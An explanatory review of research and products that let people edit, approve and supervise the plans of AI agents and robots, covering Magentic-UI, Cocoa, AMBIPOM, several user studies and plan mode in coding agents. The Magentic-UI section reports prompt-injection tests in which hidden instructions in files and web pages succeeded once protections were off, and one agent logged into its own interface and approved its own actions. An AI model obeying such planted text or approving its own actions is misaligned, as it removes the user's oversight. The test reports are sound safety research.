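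Risk seems to affect how much control people want. In a survey by Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), *Preserving Sense of Agency*, 21 people compared four hypothetical household robots. When the task was risky, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies, they had a stronger preference for robots they could control. They also felt more in control of an autonomous robot they had programmed themselves than of one a professional operated remotely. The participants were all under 35 and mostly women, and they judged descriptions of the robots rather than living with them.

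Enjoyment also matters to people even when someone else will do the work. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to act as managers and assign tasks to a human worker or an AI system. They told participants how accurate each would be and how much the worker would enjoy the task compared with the alternative, on a scale from −100 to 100. When the stakes were unspecified, about 35 points of enjoyment made up for a 10-point disadvantage in accuracy. The figure was about 30 points for low-stakes projects and about 61 for high-stakes projects.

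A developer could add a term like this to MICoBot's formula, but the right weight would change with the stakes. Leaving the trade-off to a language model would not solve this problem. When Collins and colleagues gave the same decisions to 21 models, most shifted between enjoyment and accuracy much more sharply than people did as the stakes rose. The human participants were choosing for an imaginary employee, so their answers do not show how much accuracy people would give up to keep a task they enjoy.

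### Letting the person choose without asking

Another solution is to let the person do whatever she likes and have the robot work around her. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for assembling pictures from flat colored pieces. The person can pick up any available piece without announcing it. The robot chooses from the rest, avoiding pieces that might get in her way and preferring those far from her hand. She can also direct it with remarks such as "Work on the man, I work on the tree."

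Fourteen people tried this system and another that told them and the robot which piece to place next. Twelve preferred choosing for themselves, and one had no preference. Several said they liked being in control or deciding what to do. The person who preferred assigned pieces thought the robot was following a strategy and trusted it. Participants also reported less frustration when they could choose.

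They also finished faster, but they placed an average of 8.7 of the 14 pieces, instead of the seven that the other system assigned them. MICoBot's formula would penalize those extra pieces, although most of these participants preferred the arrangement in which they placed more.

Merlo and colleagues argue that repeatedly asking people to confirm a division of work interrupts them, and that letting them only accept or reject it leaves them little freedom. The alternative in their experiment gave people no say, so the experiment does not test this argument against MICoBot, which lets people make proposals. An experimenter also had to tell the system which pieces people had placed, because the camera software could not track all 14 quickly enough.

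In an earlier demonstration, the software tracked all seven pieces. When the person put one in the wrong place, the robot moved it to the right place without asking. This works for a puzzle with one solution, but at home a person may put something in an unexpected place on purpose.

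## Magentic-UI and Cocoa: editing an agent's plan before and while it acts

MICoBot's users could claim or refuse a step but could not change the list of steps. Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, lets users rewrite the list. Its agents can browse the web, write and run code, and handle files. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) expected co-planning to be less work for users than correcting an agent afterwards, since a task can take anything from a few minutes to several hours.

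Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a charger for her Surface laptop. The agent might reasonably plan to look on Amazon. If she knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger, she can change that step before the agent starts. The agent would have had no reason to ask her which site to use, because her request was clear.

### The plan and its acceptance

A component called the Orchestrator, which runs on a language model, leads a team of specialized agents. WebSurfer controls a browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer reads and converts files. The user is also on the team, so the Orchestrator can assign steps to her.

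Each step of a plan has an assigned agent, a title and some details. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a CSV file, a simple kind of table, listing the latest papers on computer use from the research site arXiv. The Orchestrator proposes two steps:

| Agent | Title | Details |
|---|---|---|
| WebSurfer | Find the latest papers | Search the site by keyword and collect information about each paper |
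| Coder | Create the CSV file | Include each paper's title, authors, date, abstract and link |

If a request is too vague, such as "book a flight", the Orchestrator asks a question first. Otherwise it displays the plan in an editor. The user can rewrite, add, delete or reorder steps, or send a message describing the changes she wants. The Orchestrator then updates the plan and shows it to her again. No step runs until she presses an "Accept" button or types her acceptance. TRAINS-95, by contrast, treated a route as accepted unless it recognized an objection.

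Magentic-UI's plans are in ordinary sentences so that users can check them easily. Plans written as computer programs could have been more flexible but harder to read. The plans cannot branch or run steps in parallel, and they are usually short. The median plan had two steps on three of the four benchmarks the developers used, which leaves many decisions to the agents.

### From a request to a revised plan

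The rest of the CSV example is invented, but it follows the procedure Mozannar and colleagues describe. The user limits the search to the past month and sends a message asking for a one-line summary of each paper. The Orchestrator adds a third step, and she accepts the plan.

During execution, the Orchestrator repeatedly answers four questions:

1. Does the plan need to change?
2. Is the current step complete?
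3. What should happen next?
4. Which agent should do it?

WebSurfer starts searching, but the site keeps returning errors. The Orchestrator stops and proposes a revised plan that gets the list from another index of papers. The user adds that she wants only papers with free full text, and accepts the revised plan. WebSurfer then continues with the new first step.

When the Orchestrator returns to the user, it does roughly what joint-intention theory requires of a partner who finds that the agreed plan won't work. The user can also pause the agents at any time, or click in the browser to take control, for example to complete a CAPTCHA, which is meant to keep out automated programs.

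However, the Orchestrator can consult the user only about changes it detects. An agent can take several actions within one step and change its approach after an error without going back to the Orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues often found agents doing more than a step's description implied.

### Checking irreversible actions

A user who accepts the step "order a Hawaiian pizza" has not yet seen the basket or the total price. The agent may also do something the step didn't mention, or open a web page with hidden instructions meant to mislead it. Magentic-UI therefore has a separate check, called ActionGuard, on each action just before an agent carries it out. The developers sorted the types of action into three groups:

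| Can the action be irreversible? | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Uploading a file | The user must approve or reject it |
| Maybe | Clicking a button | A language model decides whether to ask the user |
| Never | Scrolling | The agent goes ahead |

Clicking is in the middle group because one button may open a menu while another makes a payment. The developers instructed the language model to require approval for actions such as purchases, emails and form submissions, and whenever it was unsure.

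Because this model can also make mistakes, the agents work in isolated containers on the user's computer. They use a separate browser that starts without the user's passwords or logged-in accounts.

Mozannar and colleagues tested these protections in 24 scenarios they had written. Some contained direct requests for the agents to do something risky, while others used deceptive pop-ups or instructions hidden in files and web pages. None of the attacks succeeded against the default system.

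In most scenarios, the system stopped and asked for approval. The test does not show whether a busy user would have refused. But when the scenario was a direct request for private files, the containers kept the agents from reaching the files even with approval.

The developers also tested an experimental version with the protections switched off. The deceptive pop-ups still failed, but hidden instructions could succeed. In one case the agent logged in to Magentic-UI's own interface and approved its own actions. An approval step therefore protects the user only if the agent cannot operate the approval controls.

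### Simulated users

Mozannar and colleagues measured the value of human help on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that may require web searches, files and calculations. They ran all their tests in April and May 2025, so the scores are now dated. The agents used the language model GPT-4o. Another language model played the user, commenting on the plan and answering when the agents asked for help.

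| Simulated user | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | None |
| A stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o with notes on how to solve each task | 51.9% | 10% |

People working without the system score 92% on GAIA.

The simulated user with notes raised the number of correct answers by about 35. But it answered the question itself whenever Magentic-UI produced no answer, which happened in 18% of tasks, or about 29. Its notes came from a human-written solution that often included the answer. The developers told the simulated user not to give the answer away, and it gave it away in only 6% of the tasks that Magentic-UI answered. Still, part of the improvement may have come from the simulated user answering questions itself.

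Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in whenever they like. But real users rarely have a written solution to the task they are delegating. The test also combined help with the plan and help during execution, so it did not measure the effect of editing the plan alone. Other experiments have examined that effect separately.

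### Twelve people and three tasks

Twelve people who were familiar with AI agents, but new to Magentic-UI, tried it for an hour each. They ran three tasks at once:

- ordering a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant
- listing all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site in a file
- working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

The 12 participants gave the system a usability score of 74.58 out of 100, but only five wanted to use it frequently. Seven edited plans to include their own preferences. Participants also changed plans while the agents were working, with mixed success.

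*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports failures from what appears to be the same study. The person and the agent got the pizza task wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipe task in 5 of 10 and the aquarium task in 10 of 12. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Half of these participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. A plan to look up and compare the prices would have seemed sensible, because the agent made the mistaken choice later. Three participants noticed that ticket prices varied by day and wanted to handle this in different ways, such as using the average or only weekend prices. They would have needed to know about the variation beforehand to include this in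 the initial plan.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then compared ways of summarizing finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The designs were tested on different tasks, so the gap is only suggestive. But several people said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, so a sensible plan could make a wrong result more convincing.

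The researchers built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. People using it found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the original interface.

### When an agent should ask

Six of the 12 participants in Magentic-UI's user study thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while five wanted the agent to ask more questions about unclear tasks. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, an assumption that affected the price, and only two participants noticed.

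The developers told the Orchestrator to try the other agents before asking the user for help. They had no data on when best to interrupt the user, and arrived at this instruction through what they call "unstructured interaction with the system".

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) takes a more formal approach. It describes LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings mentioned in their email. LookOut estimated the probability *p* that the reader of a message wanted to schedule something, then compared the expected value of acting with that of not acting.

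The calculation uses four utilities, which are numbers from 0 to 1 for how good each outcome is. *A* means that the program acts and *G* that the user has the goal in question, while ¬ means "not":

- *u*(*A*, *G*): the program acts, and the user wanted it to
- *u*(*A*, ¬*G*): the program acts, but the user didn't want it to
- *u*(¬*A*, *G*): the program does nothing, but the user wanted it to act
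- *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*): the program does nothing, and the user didn't want it to act.

The expected utilities are

acting = *p* × *u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*A*, ¬*G*)

not acting = *p* × *u*(¬*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*)

At the threshold *p*\*, the two are equal. Collecting the terms gives

*p*\* × [*u*(*A*, *G*) − *u*(¬*A*, *G*)] = (1 − *p*\*) × [*u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*) − *u*(*A*, ¬*G*)]

The first bracket is the benefit *B* of acting when the user wants it. The second is the cost *C* of acting when she doesn't. If both are positive, then

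*p*\* = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The program should act when *p* is above this threshold. For instance, if an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold is 50%.

Suppose an agent has found a shuttle for tomorrow morning but is unsure whether the user wants it to book a seat or only report the times. It can also ask her, an option Horvitz adds to the calculation.

| What the agent does | Utility if she wants a booking | Utility if she doesn't |
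|---|---|---|
| Books | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Doesn't book | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Asks | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the agent could not ask, *B* would be 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 and *C* would be 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The threshold would be 0.8 / 1.2, so the agent should book if *p* is above about 67%.

If the agent can also ask, the same method gives two thresholds. Asking becomes better than doing nothing at 0.1 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 25%, and booking becomes better than asking at 0.7 / (0.1 + 0.7), or 87.5%. Between these values, the agent should ask.

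The thresholds change with the situation. If the user can cancel for free, an unwanted booking might have a utility of 0.8 instead of 0.2, and the agent should book once *p* passes 50%. If cancelling is still costly but the user is busy, so that asking has a utility of only 0.75, the agent should ask only when *p* is between about 63% and 69%.

This reasoning supports what Magentic-UI's users wanted. An unwanted item in a shopping cart is easy to remove, so asking about it gains little. Asking where the family lives is more worthwhile, because the question takes only a moment to answer and a wrong assumption can spoil the whole comparison.

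But the formula needs numbers that a general-purpose agent may not have. LookOut dealt with one kind of goal, and its developers trained it on about 1,000 emails. An agent that accepts any request would have to estimate the probability that the user wants something nobody listed in advance. Someone must also choose the utilities. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the thresholds directly.

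The example also lets the agent spend money without permission once it is sure enough. A user may want to authorize every payment, including those she would have agreed to. The formula can represent this with a lower utility for a booking she wanted but did not authorize. If that utility falls below 0.9, the agent should ask before booking, whatever the value of *p*.

### Cocoa and the division of steps

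Magentic-UI can assign a step to the user, but its instructions make this mainly a fallback. In Cocoa, an assistant for researchers, users decide which steps to do themselves. For *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) first interviewed nine doctoral students about their work. The students wanted help finding and understanding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves.

Cocoa works inside a document editor. In Feng and colleagues' example, a researcher called Nora highlights a question in her notes about how AI agents can get feedback from people. Cocoa suggests several plans, and she chooses one. Each step has a switch that assigns it to her or to the agent. She assigns the agent to search for relevant topics and herself to choose the first papers.

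Nora can run the plan one step at a time, or let the agent continue until it reaches a step assigned to her. She can also edit the results of a step before the agent uses them in the next one, for example by removing irrelevant papers. She can reassign a later step to herself without starting again.

When an edit makes the later steps unsuitable, Cocoa replaces them automatically. Some participants wanted to keep the old steps because their results were still useful. The earlier TRIPS system avoided some of this trouble by preserving as much of the existing plan as possible.

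Sixteen researchers tested Cocoa on open questions from their own projects, spending about 25 minutes with it and about as long with a chat assistant. Both systems used the same GPT-4o agent and paper-search tools.

| Measure | Cocoa | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Median rating for ease of steering, out of 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Median rating for ease of use, out of 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Median rating for usefulness, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
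| Time spent inspecting results | 33.6% | 54.1% |
| Time spent editing results or doing one's own steps | 15.2% | 3.1% |

Of the three ratings, only steering differed significantly. Cocoa gave people more control, but the study provides no evidence that it gave them more useful results. The chat assistant had no editable plan, so the comparison cannot separate the benefits of editing a plan, dividing up the steps and correcting results along the way. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a chat assistant with an editable plan would have helped separate them.

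Participants completed 86 steps, of which they edited 28 and reassigned 15. Most assigned every step to the agent, including those Cocoa had assigned to them. Some were curious about what the agent would do, and one said they had too little time to do the steps themselves.

Seven of the participants went on to use Cocoa for a week in their own research, and they kept more of the steps for themselves than in the lab, including strategic decisions, close reading and developing arguments. One often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main new idea, and she did not trust the agent with something nobody had done before. The group was small and had volunteered to continue, but the change suggests that a short lab test can underestimate how much of a task people want to do themselves.

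### Planning one step at a time

Microsoft has since released a successor to Magentic-UI that runs on small models, which can work on a user's own hardware. A video, Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite* (2026), introduced it in May 2026. The project's code page, Microsoft's *MagenticLite*, still offers the earlier version for use with larger models.

Its small browsing model, Fara1.5, has scored higher than Magentic-UI did with o4-mini on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses 15 live websites. Magentic-UI completed 82.2% of the tasks in 2025. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 86.6% for the medium-sized version of the model. The comparison is approximate because researchers run and grade WebVoyager in different ways.

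MagenticLite also plans differently. Microsoft Research's release announcement, *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, says that it plans incrementally so that it can change course more easily during long tasks. Users can still watch the agent, take control and approve critical actions, but the announcement does not mention a full plan that they edit and accept at the start. Incremental planning gives users less to review at once and lets the agent take account of what it has just found, but it also makes it harder for users to see what the agent will do later.

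The developers also changed how the browsing model handles irreversible actions, such as making a payment or submitting a form. They had trained its predecessor, Fara-7B, always to stop at these steps, but Fara1.5 can complete them with permission. Awadallah and colleagues trained it to check whether the user has given permission, specified the task fully and supplied the necessary personal information.

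If a user provides everything needed to register for a workshop but does not mention submitting the form, Fara1.5 should fill in the form and ask before submitting it. If the request includes permission to submit, Fara1.5 should submit the form without asking again.

Giving an agent permission in advance saves an interruption, but users may not yet know what they are agreeing to. In one of the developers' examples, a user asks Fara1.5 to book a flight and gives it permission to complete the purchase. Fara1.5 should ask for any missing information and then buy the ticket, but the training rules do not require it to tell the user the fare first.

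## Experiments on people correcting plans written by language models

People benefit from being able to edit a plan only if they notice what is wrong with it and the system then makes the change they want. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested one or both of these conditions, often with plans that already contained mistakes.

### AMBIPOM's ways of changing a plan

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AMBIPOM, a prototype in which a language model (GPT-4o) plans how to answer a question using four agents that specialize in code, mathematics, web search and common sense. AMBIPOM shows the plan as a graph, rather than as a list like Magentic-UI. Each box is a step for one agent, and each arrow shows a result being passed to a later step that needs it.

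The ways of editing a plan differ along three axes:

- mode: the user describes the change in text or edits the graph directly
- scope: the change applies to the whole plan or to a part the user has selected
- level: the edit is small, such as deleting one step, or compound, such as merging several steps into one.

In the rules below, *P* is the current plan, *P*′ is the revised plan and *S* is the selected part. *P* − *S* is the plan without that part, and ⊕ means putting the revised part back.

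| Kind of edit | How AMBIPOM updates the plan |
|---|---|
| Text about the whole plan | *P*′ = planner(*P*, text) |
| Text about a selected part | *P*′ = planner(*S*, text) ⊕ (*P* − *S*) |
| Direct edit, small or compound | *P*′ = apply(*P*, edits) |
| Automatic merge or split | edits = planner(*S*), then *P*′ = apply(*P*, edits) |

A direct edit does not involve the language model, so the user gets exactly the change she made. When she writes about a selected part, the planner receives only that part and the inputs and outputs that connect it to the rest. He, Kim and colleagues withheld the rest of the plan because irrelevant details could lead the model to break the required format, but without it the planner can't check how the other steps use its results.

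### Thirteen people with faulty plans

The 13 participants were volunteers from one industrial research laboratory, and all used language models at least daily. Each person tried two versions of the system, in varying order. The basic version let them enter text about the whole plan and make small direct edits. The full version also let them enter text about a selected part and make compound edits.

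Participants did four tasks with each version, starting from supplied plans that could contain errors. One task was to find the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books, and another was to find the distance between two basketball players' birthplaces.

| Average | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71% | 63% |
| Completeness of the plan, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
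| Minutes per task | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Rounds of editing and running the plan | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Individual operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Mental effort of direct editing, out of 7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The first row amounts to 37 correct answers out of 52 with the basic tools and 33 with the extra tools, a difference too small to show that the basic tools are better. The extra tools made direct editing feel easier, but there is no sign that they improved the plans. He, Kim and colleagues suggest that richer tools make changes easier to write but leave users with more work checking them and fitting them into the plan.

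Most participants combined several tools, often using text for a large change and then fixing the details by hand. Nobody chose manual editing as their favorite method, but people relied on it when they knew exactly what they wanted. One participant compared rewriting the whole plan to "rolling a dice" and worried that it would "blow up" the plan.

In 169 of their 178 text messages, participants told the planner what to change. In the other nine, they described a problem and asked for a correction. The planner could have proposed repairs, but participants mostly worked them out themselves.

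Ten of the 13 participants reviewed and cleaned up the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures to guide their edits. At first, participants often redid calculations or inspected intermediate results, but later in the session they were more likely to accept an answer because it looked plausible. He, Kim and colleagues attribute this change to fatigue. The sessions were long enough to be tiring, at 70 to 171 minutes.

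They also report that trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7 as checking declined, and call this a "trust-fatigue paradox." However, the first score measured participants' trust in the accuracy of information from language models, while the second measured their trust in AMBIPOM's automatic merges and splits. Someone might reasonably doubt a model's facts and still trust it to split a step in two. The evidence that checking declined also comes from the researchers' observations, not a count of checks, so the study does not show that growing trust caused the decline.

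Outside the laboratory, experience may change both how much people check agents' work and how they check it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve agents' actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agents more often.

### Rewriting the whole plan or only a part

To test how well the planner carried out requests, He, Kim and colleagues made 1,150 damaged plans from 200 correct ones, for example by removing a step or assigning a step to the wrong agent. They then gave the planner an instruction that described how to undo the damage.

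They compared rewriting the whole plan with rewriting only the selected part. In a further condition, the planner read the whole plan and produced a sequence of edits, such as adding a step and connecting it to another. For 50 arithmetic questions, they also ran the repaired plans and checked the answers:

| Repair needed | Whole plan rewritten | Selected part rewritten | Selected part rewritten with the whole plan in view | Sequence of edits |
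|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% | 27% |
| Reword a step | 86% | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Give a step to another agent | 86% | 80% | 72% | 86% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% | 37% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% | 17% |
| Average | 84% | 55% | 66% | 55% |

These figures leave out repairs that AMBIPOM could not apply to the plan, including 53 of the 250 edit sequences. If those 53 count as failures, the average for edit sequences falls to about 44%.

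An invented example shows how such failures can happen. A four-step plan works out what each student must pay for a school trip. It calculates the cost of the tickets, calculates the cost of the bus, adds the two, and divides the total by the number of students, but it leaves out a group discount on the tickets.

The user selects the ticket step and asks for a discount step after it. The planner receives only the ticket step and the information that another step uses its result. It may write a correct discount step but leave the addition step using the full ticket price. A planner that rewrites the whole plan also receives the addition step, so it can connect that step to the discounted price.

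A planner that produces a sequence of edits also has access to the addition step, but it has to add the discount step, connect it on both sides and remove the old connection from the tickets to the total. One wrong edit can make the answer wrong, and later edits may depend on earlier ones. Rewording a step is easier because nothing outside that step has to change, as when the user only wants the ticket step to use the child price.

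Rewriting the whole plan to add the discount has a different risk, because the planner may also change the bus step and perhaps undo a correction the user made earlier. Rewriting only the ticket step leaves the bus step unchanged.

In the benchmark, partial rewriting and edit sequences left all the other steps unchanged. When the planner rewrote the whole plan, it left 97% to 100% of them unchanged, depending on the kind of repair. Unwanted changes were rarer than the participants feared. But even a rare change can create a lot of work if the user has to search the whole plan for it, which is one reason TRIPS followed the principle of minimal change.

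In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), people made 24 requests to change a robot's plan. They rated four of the results as only partly satisfactory, in some cases because the language model had added changes nobody had asked for.

He, Kim and colleagues recommend showing users a preview of each change and checking its connections before applying it. A preview would make rewriting the whole plan less risky, because the user could see immediately whether the bus step had changed.

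The benchmark does not completely isolate the effect of scope, because the wording of the instructions also differed. Instructions for the whole plan identified steps by number, while instructions for a selected part referred to the selection. The instructions also specified exactly what to repair. A user who knew only that the price looked too high would give the planner a harder task.

### Trust in plausible plans

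AMBIPOM's participants knew their task was to repair plans, whereas *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) mixed correct plans with flawed ones. The study recruited 347 people online to do six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model at the time. The analysis covered the 248 people who remained after exclusions, for example for failing attention checks. The agent's actions were simulated, so nobody spent real money.

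The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan before the agent started, and another could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plan. A third group could do both, and the fourth could do neither. The table gives the share of correct results:

| Task | Supplied plan | No involvement | Execution only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
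| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Overall, involving people made no significant difference to accuracy. Its effect depended on the task.

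The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it never carried out the second. Users could fix this by splitting the step, but few got the task right. People who could intervene only during execution had no way to add the missing action.

Editing made correct plans worse. The three plans that were already correct fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point quality scale after people edited them. In the alarm task, this led to significantly more wrong results. The harm may have been slightly larger than measured, because the researchers excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

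Supervision during execution helped with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. People who could correct its actions had a chance to catch this, and their success rate was several times higher. Comparing a specific choice with the request may be easier than predicting from a plan what the agent will do.

Even with a high-quality plan, the agent reached the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases, mostly because it got a detail of an action wrong or failed to produce a valid action.

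He, Demartini and Gadiraju asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. In the groups that could not edit plans, between 79% and 97% trusted the flawed plans. Letting people edit did not significantly improve the match between their trust and the quality of the plan, and in the alarm task it made the match worse. Editing also increased mental demand and frustration. It lowered people's confidence in plans but did not make people better at telling good plans from bad ones.

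Some of this trust was more reasonable than it sounds. The researchers counted trust as misplaced whenever a plan was imperfect, but the credit card plan led to the correct result in 78% of fully automatic sessions. The currency task is clearer evidence of misplaced trust. Its plan never worked for the groups that could not edit it, yet at least 80% of the people in those groups trusted it. Participants had also seen a tutorial on how steps became actions, so they had some of the information needed to spot the flaw.

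All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, and all three correct plans were for less risky ones. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a bad plan from the effect of a risky task.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, measured both how much people trusted a planner and how accurately they evaluated its plans. Explanations made people's evaluations more accurate but barely changed their trust. A procedure for refining the plans raised trust without significantly improving evaluations. Seeing a planner revise its plans may therefore lead people to trust it more than they should.

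People have similar trouble judging finished work, even from a stronger model. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested their new review interface with an agent that ran on GPT-5. The scores imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that their average confidence in those mistakes was 3.6 out of 7 with the old interface and 4.8 with the new one. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface because participants rejected fewer correct answers.

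### Planning with a spreadsheet agent

People may value a say in the plan even when it does not improve the result. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 people and two versions of an agent for Microsoft Excel. One version asked questions and proposed a plan of up to seven steps before changing the spreadsheet. The other started work immediately. Each person used both versions on similar tasks, such as making a household budget and a personal schedule.

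The finished spreadsheets had similar contents. Tasks took longer with the planning version (10.4 minutes compared with 8.8), but people then spent fewer turns refining the spreadsheet (1.4 compared with 2.2). They preferred the planning version on almost every measure of creativity and collaboration, although they were about equally satisfied with the spreadsheets.

Only ten of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly in the plan panel. Yet 14 spoke positively about being able to edit or rearrange the steps. Kumar and colleagues conclude that such controls can improve the experience even when people don't use them. In light of the experiment with flawed plans, this benefit has a drawback, because someone can feel in control of a plan without having found its flaws.

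The agent's questions drew out more new requirements than the plan did. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, and their answers supplied 37% of their new requirements. Only 7% came after they had seen a plan, compared with 35% that came after people saw the spreadsheet in the version that started immediately. The total number of requirements was about the same, so the questions mostly prompted people to mention requirements earlier.

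Not everyone preferred the planning version. People who stated many requirements at the outset enjoyed the immediate version more, and one participant liked it because "You can just change your mind on the fly." The preference for planning may also come partly from the tutorial, which demonstrated the planning version's special controls but had no equivalent for the immediate version.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested a system that lets people inspect, question and redirect each step as the agent works. Several participants thought this control became more valuable when steps depended on each other and mistakes were more likely. Changing one step without looking at the others is also most dangerous under these conditions.

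### Small samples and supplied errors

With 13 participants, the AMBIPOM study could reveal unexpected ways of working, such as combining text with manual repairs, but could not reliably detect a modest difference in success. One or two people performing unusually badly could account for the whole gap of four answers.

The experiment with 248 people can estimate differences between groups much better, but it covers only six tasks. The flaw in the currency plan mattered because of how this particular agent turned steps into actions. People might have been better at noticing a wrong amount or date.

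When researchers put errors into a plan themselves, they can measure how well people check it, because they know what a careful person should find. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests doing the same outside the laboratory, by planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. A missed error is more direct evidence of poor checking than a quick approval, which might only mean that the work was easy to review.

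But supplied errors don't show how often people would encounter errors in practice, or what they would look like. He, Kim and colleagues partly addressed this by having three models write plans for their 200 benchmark questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the system could not read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced five. Most faults were wrong connections or mismatched inputs and outputs, and many plans had several faults.

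The researchers then tried to repair GPT-3.5 Turbo's 51 faulty plans, using a stronger model to simulate the user. Judging by the answers, rewriting the whole plan repaired 20 of them, and rewriting a selected part repaired one. Whole-plan rewriting therefore also did better on natural errors. Repairs succeeded far less often than in the main benchmark, partly because the simulated user had to find the fault before describing it and, for partial rewriting, also select the right steps.

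Only about one in 40 of GPT-5-mini's plans has a fault. Participants who see faulty plans throughout an experiment have good reason to keep looking for faults, so such experiments may overestimate how carefully people would check a planner that is usually right.

Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied naturally occurring failures in *PLOVER*. Their agent operates ordinary software through the screen, and a user can correct the remaining steps of its plan without losing the work already done. The agent failed to complete 26 of 38 difficult tasks by itself. When the researchers reran those 26 with expert guidance, 17 succeeded completely and six partly, with an average of about two interventions per task.

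Some of these tasks might have gone better on a second attempt even without help. The result still suggests that many failed plans can be repaired when an expert is watching. It provides little evidence about whether an ordinary user would notice the problem in time, which was the main difficulty in the currency task.

Evidence from everyday work is harder to find. Some programmers save an agent's plans alongside their code, and *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) calls the effect of these files on outcomes the most pressing open question. It proposes comparing code changes made with and without a saved plan in the same project, by how quickly developers merge them and how often they later undo them.

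## Plan approval in commercial coding and research agents

Several companies have built plan approval into coding agents, which read and edit a software project's files and run commands. The feature is usually called plan mode. As Kumar and colleagues define it, the agent usually asks questions, then presents a plan for the user to review before the agent starts work.

### Who writes the plan and what acceptance permits

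In Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent writes the first plan. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude reads files and runs commands to explore the project, but normally can't edit the code until the user approves the plan. The user can ask for changes or rewrite the plan in a text editor.

When the user approves the plan, she also chooses how closely to supervise the work. She can review each edit or let Claude work in auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, checks actions in her place.

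Plan mode used to depend more on Claude's cooperation. *What is plan mode* (2025) found that it was essentially a short prompt and that the file-editing tool remained available. Anthropic now says edits are blocked until approval, except in terminal sessions where the user has enabled the option to bypass permission checks.

OpenAI's Codex also writes the first plan. The *Codex Manual* recommends plan mode for tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. A user with a rough idea can first ask Codex to interview her and challenge her assumptions. In *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex code, the program displays "Implement this plan?" after it writes a plan.

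Two other settings limit what Codex can do while it works. The approval mode determines when Codex must ask before running a command, and the sandbox determines which files it can read or change. Network access is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Codex*.

OpenAI's *Codex app commands* suggests shaping a goal in plan mode and then setting it as a persistent objective. While Codex works towards the goal, the user can edit its text, pause the work or clear the goal.

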